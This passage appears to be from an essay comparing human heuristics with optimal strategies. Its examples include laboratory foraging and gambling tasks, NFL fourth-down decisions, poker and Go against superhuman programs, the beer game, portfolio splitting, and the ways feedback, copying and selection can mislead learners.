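Laboratory tasks allow a closer comparison, because the experimenter sets the rules and the payoffs. In *Heuristic and optimal policy computations in the human brain during sequential decision-making* (2018), Korn and Bach had 49 people play a game about surviving for five days in a forest. A player starts with up to 5 points of energy and starves at 0. Each day she can wait and lose 1 point, or forage and either gain points or lose 2. The chance of foraging successfully depends on that day's weather, and each forest has two equally likely kinds. She earns money only if she is alive at the end.

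In one forest, foraging succeeds with probability 0.6 in good weather and 0.1 in bad weather, and a success adds 1 point. Suppose the weather is good and the player has 2 points left. On the last day she should wait, because waiting guarantees survival and foraging carries a 40 per cent chance of starving. On the day before, she should forage. With probability 0.6 she reaches 3 points and can safely wait on the last day. If she waits instead, she has 1 point left and must forage the next day in whatever weather comes, with an average success probability of only 0.35. Finding the optimal policy requires working backwards like this from the last day for every combination of energy and weather.

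A simple shortcut is to look only at today's chance of success. In simulations, players who did this starved in 15 per cent of forests, while every other shortcut that Korn and Bach simulated led to starvation more than 17 per cent of the time. This shortcut was also the best single predictor of what people chose. The optimal policy explained part of the remaining variation, and explained it better than the other shortcuts did, although in the smaller of the two groups it was indistinguishable from a simpler rule on one statistical measure. On the choices where the shortcut and the optimal policy differed, about 19 per cent of the total, people answered about 90 milliseconds faster when they followed the shortcut.

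People therefore seem to have picked the best of the available shortcuts and sometimes corrected it by thinking ahead. These comparisons show which rules people's choices resemble, but they do not measure how much more often people starved than an optimal player would have.

A series of online experiments on planning came closer to measuring the loss. Players moved a cartoon spider through a web in which 16 spots each hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. They made three moves per round. Before moving, they could click on spots to reveal their values, with a three-second delay per click, so the clicks showed what each player considered and in what order. In the first experiment, 95 players scored on average 0.92 points a round less than the best strategy could have scored with as many clicks, and 4.94 points more than they would have by clicking at random. They therefore achieved about 84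 per cent of the possible improvement over random clicking.

Players also changed their strategy with the environment. When large gains and losses could lie only at the start of a path, they compared the starts of several paths. When the large values lay only at the ends, they followed one path to its end. In a later version that let them click anywhere, many looked at the ends first. Players tended to search forwards from the spider's position even when they had no reason to, but this reduced their performance very little.

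The researchers suggest that people were so far-sighted here because they practised intensively and saw reliable results at once, which people often cannot do elsewhere. The revealed numbers also stayed on the screen, so nobody had to remember them, and nothing unexpected could happen after the spider set off.

People's strategies did less well in gambling tasks. In *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, Krueger, Callaway and colleagues (2022) applied Lieder's method for computing heuristics to 50 environments and tested 2,368 people in them, about 47 in each. Each player chose one of six gambles, each with four possible outcomes. Players knew how likely each outcome was, but the 24 payoffs were hidden, and in most environments players lost points for each one they uncovered.

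People used the same four strategies as the model. They looked at every gamble's payoff for the likeliest outcome, stopped at the first good one, checked the second-likeliest outcome for a few promising gambles, or uncovered nearly everything. When the stakes or the price of information changed, they mostly shifted between strategies in the direction the model predicted. Yet they earned only 57.1 per cent as many points as the model. Krueger and colleagues divided the shortfall among four causes:

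| Cause | Share of the shortfall |
|---|---|
| Using the wrong strategy in a given round | 63.0% |
| Costs the model ignores, such as the effort of clicking | 23.0% |
| Carrying out the right strategy badly | 7.2% |
| Choosing a worse gamble than the uncovered payoffs justified | 6.8% |

More than a third of people's shortfall came from rounds in which they gambled at random when they should have looked at something first. Looking takes effort, and a defender of resource rationality can allow for that. But when the researchers added a penalty for each click so that the model looked at as little as people did, its score fell by only 9 per cent. People earned about 63 per cent as much as this adjusted model.

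The published version, *Identifying Resource-Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (2024), concludes that people "generally make good use of their limited cognitive resources". That is truer of the strategies they know than of their scores. These players already had the right heuristics, and their scores fell short mostly because they didn't always know when to use each one.

### Fourth down

Perhaps people do better when they are experts with a lot to lose. In the early 2000s, head coaches in the National Football League earned about $3 million a year on average, and more than a fifth of them left their jobs each year. They faced the same decision repeatedly, in public, with complete records of what everyone else had done.

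In American football, a team has four attempts, called downs, to move the ball ten yards. If it fails, the other team takes over where the ball is. So on fourth down teams usually kick, either at the goal for three points or far down the field (a punt). They can instead "go for it" and try to gain the remaining yards.

Romer (2005), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, used the fourth-down decision to test an argument much like Su's. Economists commonly assume that firms maximise profits. Milton Friedman defended the assumption in 1953 by saying that firms which did otherwise would not survive, and that this "natural selection" helps to validate it. In *Strategies on fourth down from a mathematical point of view*, Romer explains that economists expect managers to reach the same decisions through intuition, imitation and trial and error as they would by doing dynamic programming, which economists don't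 imagine them doing.

Romer did the dynamic programming. He took 11,112 situations from the first quarters of 732 games played between 1998 and 2000, and estimated how many points each was worth. He used only first quarters because the clock and the score distort choices later in a game. The value V_i of situation *i* satisfies

$$V_i = \mathbb{E}\left[P + B\,V_j\right]$$

where *P* is the number of points the team scores before the next situation *j*, minus any it concedes. *B* is 1 if the team still has the ball in that situation and −1 if the opponent has it.

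Consider a team on fourth down, two yards from the opponent's goal line. A kick is almost certain to score, and is worth 2.4 points once one allows for the opponent's next possession. A touchdown is worth 6.4. If the attempt fails, the opponent gets the ball in a terrible position, which is worth roughly 1.5 points to the team that failed. With *p* for the chance of a touchdown, the two options are equal when

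$$6.4\,p + 1.5\,(1-p) = 2.4$$

which gives *p* of about 18 per cent. The actual chance was around 45 per cent, so going for it raised a team's chance of winning the game by about 3 percentage points. Teams met this situation nine times in Romer's sample and kicked every time.

Teams showed the same caution all over the field. They went for it in only 9 of the 1,604 cases where kicking was better on average, and kicked in 959 of the 1,068 cases where going for it was better. Romer checked whether coaches knew something that his averages left out. If they had gone for it only when their chances were unusually good, those attempts should have succeeded more often than similar plays on third down, but they did not. He also found no sign that a failed attempt demoralised a team.

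Despite this, better choices would add few wins. A team that corrected all its fourth-down choices in the first quarter would have raised its chance of winning by about half a percentage point. Over a whole game, Romer's rough estimate is 2.1 percentage points, or slightly more than one extra win every three seasons. The total effect is small because the mistaken kicks came up less than once per team per quarter. An effect this small is also hard for a coach to notice from his own results.

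Later work has made the benchmark less certain. *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* (2023) reports that nearly all researchers agree teams used to be too cautious. It also cites a finding by Michael Lopez that earlier studies may have exaggerated the problem, because the records round the distance to go, while a coach can see whether his team needs an inch or a yard. *Analytics, have some humility* (2023) gives an example in which a standard analysis favours going for it by 1.1 percentage points of win probability, but 44 per cent of the models refitted to resampled data favoured the kick.

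Coaches may be maximising something else. *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) assumes that they choose optimally and finds the attitude to risk that best explains their choices from 2014 to 2022, which is a strong concern with bad outcomes. This is a useful description, but the method would have produced some attitude to risk whatever the coaches had done. As Romer points out, caution about points also makes no sense for someone who only wants to win. Each game ends in a win or a loss, so even a coach who dreads losing should maximise his chance of winning. But he may also want to keep his job, and a failed gamble may draw more blame than a routine punt.

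Coaches have slowly become bolder. Virgil Carter and Robert Machol had published advice similar to Romer's in 1978, yet an ESPN column written after Romer's paper came out described people in the sport as finding it easier to resist the idea than to rethink their habits. That had changed by October 2026. Smith (2026), in *Ben Johnson is going for it on fourth down even more than Dan Campbell*, reported that Campbell's team had gone for it on fourth down late in a game on its own 24-yard line, where a failure gives the opponent a very good chance to score. Decades of competition had not produced this style of play before outsiders published their calculations.

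### Poker players and Go players

Programs now play poker and Go better than any person, so researchers can check people's habits against stronger play, even though nobody can compute the best policy for either game.

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's poker program Pluribus (2019) learned six-player no-limit Texas hold'em by playing against copies of itself, without records of human games. It then played 10,000 hands against elite professionals, five at a time, and won about 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. The big blind is the larger of two bets that players must make before the cards are dealt.

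Professionals have long advised against "limping", which means entering a hand by matching the big blind instead of raising. Consistent with this advice, Pluribus limped early in its training but gradually stopped, except in the seat where the player has already put in half the big blind. Another piece of poker lore is that players should not "donk bet", which means opening a betting round with a bet after only calling in the previous round. Pluribus does this far more often than professionals do.

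Both rules came from the same players, who had tested them in the same money games, so nothing in the rules' history indicated which one a stronger player would follow. But Pluribus is not a perfect standard. In a game with more than two players, a strategy that does well against copies of itself may not be the best one against people, and a human who copied Pluribus's donk bets without the rest of its strategy might well lose money.

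People have played Go for more than two thousand years, and professionals study it full time from childhood. After the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, an improved version played 60 online games against top professionals and lost none. Its style contradicted some standard teaching. For example, teachers had discouraged players from invading a corner at the "3-3 point" early in the game, but AlphaGo did it often, and professionals now do it routinely.

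In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move the program would have chosen. By this measure, the quality of human play hardly changed for more than six decades, then rose clearly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also began to make more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and those new moves tended to be good.

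Professionals did partly learn to imitate the program that was grading them, and such programs have weaknesses. In 2022 researchers trained an opponent that regularly beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, by luring it into a kind of position it misjudged. But the choice of grading method can't explain 60 games without a loss, which show that 60 years of professional competition had left large improvements undiscovered.

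A smaller test in chess had a similar result. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap*, Schut and colleagues (2025) searched the program AlphaZero for ideas missing from human games and showed examples to four leading grandmasters. All four became better at finding the program's moves in positions that used the same ideas. Even the best players in the world still had something to learn, though four players are too few to say how much they gained.

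### The beer game

The largest loss in this collection comes from a game about selling beer in Sterman's *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989). Teams of four ran a supply chain, with one player each as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week every player filled the orders he received and ordered from the next player up the chain. A case in stock cost $0.50 a week, and a case he owed but could not deliver cost $1. Orders took about two weeks to arrive, and shipments took about two more. The players could not talk to each other, and only the retailer saw what customers bought.

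Customers bought 4 cases a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week from then on. This single change caused shortages that spread from the retailer to the factory. Everyone ordered more, and a large amount of beer arrived after the shortages were over. The average team's costs were $2,028, compared with Sterman's benchmark of $204.

He found that a simple rule described most players' orders well:

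$$\text{order} = \text{expected demand} + \alpha\,(\text{target} - \text{stock} - \beta \times \text{beer on order})$$

α is the share of any shortfall that the player tries to make up each week. Orders cannot fall below zero. β measures how fully he accounts for beer he has ordered but not yet received. It should be 1, but the average player's was 0.34. A wholesaler who is 20 cases short might order 10 extra cases every week until deliveries start to rise. If deliveries take four weeks, he will have ordered 40 extra cases before the first 10 arrive.

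The benchmark was the players' own rule with better settings, which Sterman found by simulation. It would have cost a tenth as much as the players' decisions, although its settings were chosen for this pattern of demand. Anyone could follow it with pencil and paper, so the players did not fail because the optimum was too hard to compute. Their own heuristic would have worked tolerably well in a shop where deliveries come the next day.

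### Splitting money equally

An investor who divides her money equally among the available assets ignores everything known about them. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) tested this rule against 14 methods that use past returns to choose the proportions. None of the 14 consistently beat the equal split in later months across seven datasets, mostly groups of shares.

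An equal split can do better because there is too little data to estimate the differences between assets reliably, just as the commuter did better by ignoring the day of the week. If an asset's yearly returns have a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, then after ten years the standard error of its average return is 16/√10, or about 5 points. That is about as large as the extra return investors usually hope to get from shares. An optimiser that treats such estimates as exact puts large sums on differences that are mostly noise. DeMiguel and colleagues estimated from simulations based on the American stock market that the standard method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat an equal split of 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) for 50.

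Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010) replied in *In Defense of Optimization* that the earlier study had given the optimisers foolish inputs. It estimated returns from the last five or ten years, which can imply that an investor expects risky assets to lose money, and no sensible investor would believe this. When Kritzman and colleagues used much longer histories, or simple assumptions that ignored recent returns, optimised portfolios beat the equal split.

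Both results can be right. An equal split is hard to beat for someone who knows only the recent past, but sensible expectations about the future make it easier to beat. How well the split does also depends on which assets are on the list. Benartzi and Thaler found in 2001 that many people saving for retirement spread their money evenly over whatever funds their employer offered, so those whose plans listed more share funds held more shares. DeMiguel and colleagues tested the rule on lists that researchers had put together sensibly, which partly explains why it did well.

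### Where the gaps are small

Su's claim concerns sequential decisions, and not all of these tasks qualify. A small investor's decision this month has almost no effect on next month's market, apart from trading fees. In the spider's web and the gambling task, players search for information sequentially, but they could fix their route through the web in advance, and the gamble itself is a single choice.

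| Task | Do choices change later situations? | When does the effect of a choice show? | How far people fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching a ball | Yes | At once | Movements like the model's; loss not measured |
| Foraging | Yes | Energy at once, survival within five days | Best shortcut, partly corrected; loss not measured |
| Spider's web | Only during the search | At once | 0.92 points a round |
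| Gambling | Only during the search | At once | 43% of the model's points |
| Fourth down | Yes | Blurred by the rest of the game | About 2 percentage points of win probability |
| Poker | Yes | Over thousands of hands | 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands |
| Go | Yes | At the end of the game | No wins in 60 games |
| Beer game | Yes | After about four weeks of play | Costs ten times the benchmark |
| Equal split | Barely | Over decades | Depends on what the investor knows |

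Comparisons across these tasks can show only a rough pattern, because the results are in different units and researchers picked the tasks for their own reasons. People come closest to the best solution when they can see the effect of an action while there is still time to correct it. A fielder gets a new view of the ball many times a second, while a player in the beer game can't see a mistake for a month. People also do better when a simple clue tracks long-run value well, as the day's chance of success does in the forest task. In the beer game, the most obvious clue, an empty warehouse, is badly misleading, because the beer to fill it may already be on its way.

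A small gap between human and optimal results can also have little to do with skill. Many ways of dividing money among similar assets perform nearly equally well, and bad decisions to kick on fourth down are too rare to lose many games. In such cases people's results are close to optimal because their mistakes have little effect.

The gambling task does not fit the pattern well, because its players saw their results immediately and still missed almost half the available points. They had only 20 rounds to learn, and some seem not to have tried very hard. Quick feedback is evidently not enough without practice and motivation. But football coaches and Go professionals had plenty of both, and they improved only after someone outside their usual practice worked out a better strategy.

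## How feedback shapes strategies, and how it misleads

Football coaches and Go professionals had decades of feedback and still missed strategies that outsiders or programs later found. Su has more confidence in feedback. He starts from the premise that natural selection shaped people, and adds that long interaction with the environment validated their ways of thinking. Three processes could have shaped and validated these ways of thinking. A person learns from the results of her own actions, natural selection makes some inherited tendencies more common, and people copy one another. These processes favour different things and work at very different speeds.

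### Learning, inheriting and copying

A fisherman can stay in harbour, which earns him nothing, or sail to a distant reef. A trip to the reef earns him 10 on a good day and costs him 8 on a bad one. Good and bad days are equally likely, so the reef is worth 1 a trip on average. When he learns for himself, it is his own behaviour that varies, and he keeps doing what has paid so far. A standard model moves his estimate *V* of the reef's value part of the way towards each new result *r*:

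$$V_{\text{new}} = V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much a fisherman's latest trip counts in his estimate of the reward. As he learns, the reward he himself receives tends to rise. If every trip gave a reward of exactly 1, a fisherman who began with an estimate of 0 and a learning rate of 0.1 would be within 10 per cent of the true value after 22 trips. But the reward from each trip to this reef is 9 points above or below the average. Even if he weighted all his trips equally, he would need 324 of them before an average gain of 1 was twice its standard error.

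Natural selection acts on inherited differences, such as how readily people take risks. Gene variants become more common when their carriers leave more surviving descendants. In the simplest model, a variant that gives its carriers 1 per cent more offspring takes about 920 generations to spread from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent. For people, that is more than 20,000 years, and farming began only about 12,000 years ago.

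Techniques vary because people experiment and make mistakes, and a technique survives if others choose to copy it and manage to reproduce it. If villagers copy whoever catches the most fish, catches tend to rise, but if they copy whoever tells the best stories, catches may not. A technique can spread through a village in one season, and *The experimental evolution of human culture* (2022) describes cultural evolution as faster than genetic evolution.

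### Better wheels without better theories

Researchers in France tested whether copying can improve something that nobody understands, using a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide along it. University students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries at making the wheel faster, then passed the last two settings and their scores to the next student.

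The first students' final wheels averaged 123.6 metres an hour, covering the track in about 29 seconds. The fifth students' wheels reached 145.7 metres an hour, or about 25 seconds. The fastest possible wheel would have taken about 23. The students also predicted which of two wheels would win. Random guessing would get 5 out of 10 right on average, and the first students averaged 4.6 and the fifth 4.5.

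In another 14 chains, students also handed on a written theory of how the wheel worked. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. The wheel's speed depends on how far the weights are from the axle and where the centre of mass lies. More than half of the students who inherited a theory got one that covered only one of these factors. They understood that factor better than other students and the missing one worse, and they mostly built wheels that fitted the theory.

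This strongly supports one part of Su's case, because it shows that a strategy can come to work well without its users knowing why. But conditions were favourable, since each student saw an accurate score within about half a minute, only two quantities mattered, and the scores were passed down the chain with the settings.

In a larger experiment, *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2022) tested whether copying can preserve a complicated procedure. It arranged 3,450 people in 20 populations of 12 generations. Each person had to put six images into a hidden order by comparing two at a time, and earned more for using fewer comparisons. If a pair was in the wrong order, the two images swapped places.

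Many participants found a method that computer scientists call selection sort. It compares the image in first place with each of the other five, then the image in second place with each of the remaining four, and so on, which always takes 15 comparisons. Fewer found gnome sort, which moves an image back one place at a time until a comparison produces no swap, then returns to where it left off. Gnome sort needs only five comparisons if the images are already in order, but the user has to remember where each backward sweep began.

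In half of the populations, people could see how well members of the previous generation had done before choosing whom to learn from. Gnome sort came to dominate 8 of these 10 populations. In the other 10, where people lacked this information, the easier selection sort dominated 9. By the last four generations, the average score was 0.51 with the information and 0.43 without it, on a scale where 1 is the theoretical maximum. People working alone averaged 0.33. When Thompson and colleagues gave other solitary participants as much practice as four generations would have had, they outperformed the populations without the information but not those with it.

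Copying can preserve a good procedure if people can tell who is succeeding. Otherwise, the procedure that is easiest to pass on tends to spread instead. Even with a good teacher, about 65 per cent of learners did not reach the high-scoring group.

### Why divination survives

Outside the laboratory, people often judge success badly. Many societies have used divination to find lost cattle, choose a day for battle or identify the cause of an illness. *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices* (Hong and Henrich, 2021) argues that people who consult diviners generally want accurate information, and describes fieldwork among the Yi and Wa peoples of southwestern China. A Yi diviner may drop an egg yolk into water and read the bubbles to learn which animal a sick person should sacrifice. A doubtful client can ask a second diviner, who burns a sheep's shoulder blade and checks the first answer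 against the cracks in the bone.

These clients look for evidence, compare practitioners and seek second opinions. Of the 76 villagers interviewed, 96 per cent thought some diviners were better than others. Hong and Henrich also asked 47 Yi adults how often divination and magic work. The average answer was 64 per cent, and only 9 per cent said never.

An honest observer could arrive at such a number even if the sacrifice were useless. Suppose that six illnesses in ten pass within a week whatever anyone does, so the sacrifice appears to work six times in ten. If people keep quiet about half of the failures, the stories in circulation describe six successes for every two failures, a success rate of 75 per cent. Villagers would have to compare these patients with others who made no sacrifice to discover that it does nothing.

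Hong and Henrich simulated this kind of learning over many generations, using a technique with a true success rate of 10 per cent. The average estimate of that rate settled at 19 per cent when people reported every outcome, because each new generation began with an open mind and had only limited evidence. It rose as high as 32 per cent when most failures went unreported.

Observers can also err when they infer a person's beliefs from a choice that depends on costs and benefits. If a cure is worth five times what a consultation costs, a patient who thinks the chance of success is above 20 per cent should pay the diviner. Neighbours who see her pay may conclude that she is confident, and so believe in the diviner more themselves. Singh argues in *The cultural evolution of shamanism* that competition for clients among practitioners also favours superstitions that seem plausible to people, whether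 or not they work.

Henrich has also defended some of these customs, arguing in the magazine Nautilus that people who stopped believing in bone divination might rely on their own intuitions and do worse. That could be true of a hunter whose habits make him predictable to his prey, since cracks in a bone would send him somewhere random. The practice would then help for a reason its users do not know, as with the wheel. But a practice can be old without having such a hidden benefit, and it is hard to see one in a ritual that delays treatment for appendicitis, a danger local doctors described to Hong and Henrich.

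### Kind and wicked environments

Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied the skilled intuition of people such as fire commanders. They set out to map their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein conclude that the quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a good chance to learn its regularities. An environment can be predictable enough for this and still involve a lot of luck. In poker, good bets often lose, but over many hands they reliably win more than bad ones.

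The chance to learn depends on the feedback, which Larrick and Feiler say in *Expertise in Decision Making* must be immediate and accurate. A delay makes it hard to tell which action caused a result, as players of the beer game found. Feedback also has to be frequent, because someone who chooses a pension once in her life cannot learn from her mistake. The environment must also stay the same for long enough. The fisherman needs 324 trips to judge his reef with some confidence, so he cannot do it if the fish move every 50 trips.

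Robin Hogarth, a psychologist who studied learning from experience, called environments kind or wicked depending on whether people learn the right lessons from them. In 2015 he, Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer defined an environment as kind if the setting where a person learns matches the setting where she uses what she has learned, and wicked if it doesn't. A mismatch can arise because her experience is a biased sample or because conditions have changed. Fiedler, Juslin and Denrell similarly use "wicked" for biased environments in *Sampling in Judgment and Decision Making* (2023).

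Hogarth describes a physician in early twentieth-century New York who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before any symptoms appeared. He felt patients' tongues, going from one patient to the next without washing his hands. His predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease. He had frequent, clear feedback, and each success made him more confident in a method that harmed his patients.

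### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain remarked that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never do it again, but she will never sit on a cold one either. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) argue that anyone who repeats what has succeeded also stops collecting evidence about what has failed, which they call the hot stove effect.

Suppose the fisherman gives up the reef for good as soon as his average result there falls below zero. Half of all fishermen who follow this rule lose 8 on their first trip and never return. The other half gain 10, and they all continue after the second trip because even a loss leaves them 2 ahead. But a quarter of them lose on both the second and third trips, which takes them to −6, and they give up too. By then 62.5 per cent of all the fishermen have abandoned the better option. The share reaches 74 per cent after ten trips and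 would eventually approach 85 per cent.

None of the fishermen has made an arithmetic mistake. One who overestimates the reef goes back and finds out, but one who underestimates it stays in harbour, where he gets no evidence that would correct him.

Patience would help him keep the good option, but it would also make him slower to drop a bad one. If everyone waited until after the third trip to decide, the share who kept the reef would rise from 37.5 to 50 per cent. At a worse reef, which pays 8 or costs 10, 25 per cent of fishermen would still be going there after three trips under the hasty rule, and 50 per cent under the patient rule. Denrell and March likewise conclude that, in general, slower or less precise learning reduces the bias against risky and new options but makes people persist longer with poor ones.

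The bias does not require anyone to give up completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who tries something *k* times and averages the results. If the average is above zero she tries it *h* more times, and otherwise only *l* more times, where *h* is larger than *l*. If results are normally distributed around a true value of zero with standard deviation σ, her final average is too low by

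$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{k}\,(h-l)}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,(k+l)(k+h)}$$

Suppose learners make two initial tries, then ten more after a good start or just one more after a bad start. With a standard deviation of 1, the average error is 0.141, and about 59 per cent of learners end up with a negative average. If a learner's first two results average +1 by luck, ten more tries bring her expected average down to 1/6. If they average −1, one more try raises it only to −2/3.

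Rational learners trust small samples less, and Denrell shows that if people update their beliefs by the rules of probability, their errors cancel out on average. But when results and prior beliefs are normally distributed, and learners take larger samples of what they like, more than half of them still end up with too low an opinion compared with the average they started from, while a minority with high opinions balances them. For all these learners the bias fades if they keep sampling, but someone discouraged by early losses tends not to.

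In experiments, feedback sometimes corrects people's false beliefs and sometimes doesn't. In *The road not taken* (Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues, 2026), about 600 people drew balls from two bags with identical contents. The early draws made the bags seem different, and people then chose which bag to draw from 84 times. The false belief faded when balls earned points or nothing, and when most balls lost them points. But when losses were rare, people who began by seeing a difference of 8.6 percentage points between the bags still saw one of 7 percentage points at the end. When losses are rare, someone who avoids the bag she wrongly thinks is worse will mostly get good results from the other, and can credit her choice for them.

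Other studies found limits to what the effect explains. Biele, Erev and Ert, in *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, found that the typical participant did not learn to avoid risk when the chances of winning kept changing. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* compared options that improved over time with options that got worse. People who saw only the results of their own choices picked the better option 44 per cent of the time when an option improved and 67 per cent when one got worse. For people who saw all the results, the figures were 52 and 64 per cent. Seeing the missing outcomes narrowed the gap but did not close it, so the paper attributes part of people's slowness to another cause.

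Learning from other people can reduce the biases that feedback creates or make them worse. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* finds that the risk of bias is greatest when learners give great weight to recent results or nearly always choose their current favourite, and that following the majority can protect a group. But in a 339-person experiment reported in *Transmission of social bias through observational learning*, observers adopted a demonstrator's unfounded preference for one group over another, even when they could see the rewards from both. Le Mens, Kovacs and colleagues (2023) describe a collective hot stove effect in shared valuations. For example, a restaurant whose early reviews happen to be bad gets fewer customers, and so fewer new reviews that could correct the early ones.

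### The applicants nobody admitted

The fisherman could have returned to the reef, but many decisions remove the alternative altogether. Suppose a medical school has 1,000 applicants and 200 places, and 85 per cent of all the applicants would graduate if admitted. If the admissions committee drew lots, about 170 of its 200 students would graduate. The committee could easily take this 85 per cent success rate as proof of good judgement, because its records would not show that about 680 of the rejected applicants would also have graduated. Good teaching would raise the success rate further and make the committee look even better.

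In 1979 a change in the law allowed researchers to see some of these missing outcomes. *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* recounts that the University of Texas Medical School at Houston had to admit 50 more students whom it had rejected largely because of impressions from interviews. They did about as well as the students it had originally chosen. The interviewers could not have learned this from their usual experience, however long they had worked there.

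Interviews can inspire confidence even when they contain no information. In one experiment in *Belief in the Unstructured Interview*, people predicting students' results preferred an interview with random answers to no interview.

Su's equation 7 assumes that learning does not increase an agent's prediction error. A fisherman who has given up the reef predicts that a day in harbour will earn him nothing, and he is right every day. His error is zero, so the assumption holds, but his false belief about the reef costs him 1 a day. The New York physician's predictions were accurate too. In both cases, learning reduces the error that Su measures but leaves the person with a bad strategy.

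Su recognises part of the problem when he says that an agent cannot compute its error without interaction, so false beliefs may persist. The same is true of any option an agent has stopped trying, even if it still interacts with everything else. Su also wants agents to act to gain information, which is a sensible remedy if they keep testing options they expect to be worse and accept the resulting losses. Equation 7 does not show whether people did enough of this in the past.

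### What selection favours

Even when selection works perfectly, it may not make anyone better off. In 1970 George Price published an equation that applies to genes and copied techniques alike. If *z* is any trait, such as a person's weekly earnings, and *w* is the number of children or apprentices who take after that person, then with exact copying the average of the trait changes in one generation by

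$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Suppose half the fishermen in a village use a dull method that earns 10 a week, and each trains one apprentice. The other half use a spectacular method that earns 6, and they train 1.5 apprentices each on average. The covariance between earnings and number of apprentices is −0.5 and the average number of apprentices is 1.25, so average earnings fall by 0.4, from 8 to 7.6. If nothing else changes, they keep falling towards 6, because selection favours whatever gets a method copied, which here is spectacle.

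The same can happen with genes. A trait spreads if it leads to more surviving descendants, even if it makes its carriers anxious or shortens their old age. *Adaptive rationality* (Haselton and colleagues, 2009) discusses biases that can evolve when one kind of mistake does more harm than another. If staying near a predator is 1,000 times as harmful as running from a rustle in the grass, an animal should run whenever the chance of a predator is above 0.1 per cent. This policy is good for survival, even though nearly all the animal's alarms may be false and living this way is unpleasant.

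Natural selection also acts mostly through desires. A small mutation can strengthen a taste for sugar or sex, but hardly any mutation could supply knowledge of how each choice affects the number of one's descendants. These desires served reproduction in the environments where they evolved, but they persist where sugar is cheap and contraception is available, so satisfying them today may neither improve a person's health nor leave her with more descendants.

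But selection can also produce sensible behaviour that looks foolish. A common test of rationality is whether a person's preference between two options stays the same when a third is added. In 2014 the biologists John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston showed that an animal that gathers food as fast as possible can fail this test, because some options may soon disappear and others may turn up.

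A bird with two minutes to feed might have a choice of two foods. A seed head gives 10 units of energy but takes both minutes to eat. An insect gives 6 units and takes one minute, but will fly away unless the bird catches it now. The bird should take the seed head. If there is also a berry that gives 5 units, takes one minute and will stay where it is, the bird should catch the insect and then eat the berry, for a total of 11 units. An observer who records only first choices would see the bird switch from the seed head to the insect because of a berry it didn't pick first.

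This gives some support to Su's view that human heuristics are not arbitrary, because a habit that seems irrational may suit conditions an observer has overlooked. But the bird's choice is best for gathering food in those two minutes. If the berry disappeared as quickly as the insect, the same choice would leave the bird with 6 units instead of 10.

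## What a record of success can justify

A cook decides whether food is safe by smelling it. She eats it if it smells fine and throws it away otherwise. She has eaten 300 items under this rule without falling ill. Assume that her feedback is reliable, so she has counted correctly and would have noticed if any of the food had made her ill. What can she conclude about her rule?

### Reliability, coherence and proof

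The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if the mental process that produced it is reliable, meaning that a large share of the beliefs it produces are true. He left the exact share vague, though it must be well above half. Philosophers call this view reliabilism. It makes justification depend on a belief's history, whereas coherentists ask how well the belief fits the person's other beliefs now (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reliabilist Epistemology*, 2008). For a reliabilist, if smelling food reliably separates the safe from the unsafe, the cook is justified in believing that the milk is safe, even if she knows no microbiology. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, still counts reliabilism among the leading theories of justification, despite some well-known problems.

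Coherent beliefs alone are a poor substitute for a record of success. *Cognitive Success* (Schurz and Hertwig, 2019) describes a gambler who thinks that a fair die has an even chance of landing on six. Her beliefs obey the laws of probability, so nobody can trick her into a set of bets that loses however the die lands. But if she keeps betting a dollar on six at even odds, she loses 67 cents a roll on average, and her beliefs stay coherent even after she has lost all her money. A person who always expects the opposite of what has happened before can even defend her method by its own standard, because it has always failed and she therefore expects it to succeed next time.

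A proof that a strategy is optimal would be better than any record of success, but such proofs hold only for fully described environments. David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem of 1996 shows that no prediction method is best in all environments. Schurz and Hertwig conclude that researchers should compare the methods they have. Such comparisons can be very useful. In a competition to forecast 1,514 Australian football matches, the best of 1,071 people predicted 39 per cent of the matches and averaged 0.640 on those, where 1 is perfect. If each skipped match counts as half a point, as the totals imply, that person's average over all the matches was 0.554. A method that weighted the available forecasts by each forecaster's past success covered every match and averaged 0.579.

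Schurz and Hertwig score a method by multiplying its accuracy when it gives an answer by the share of the intended cases in which it gives one. An accurate method that rarely gives an answer therefore scores low. In one simulation, four systems of logic drew conclusions from statements such as "birds normally fly". The most cautious system had an accuracy of 0.92 but answered only 1 per cent of the questions, for a score of 0.009. A less cautious system treated details such as a bird's sex as irrelevant unless it had information to the contrary. Its accuracy was only 0.47, but it answered 10.5 per cent of the questions, for a score of 0.049.

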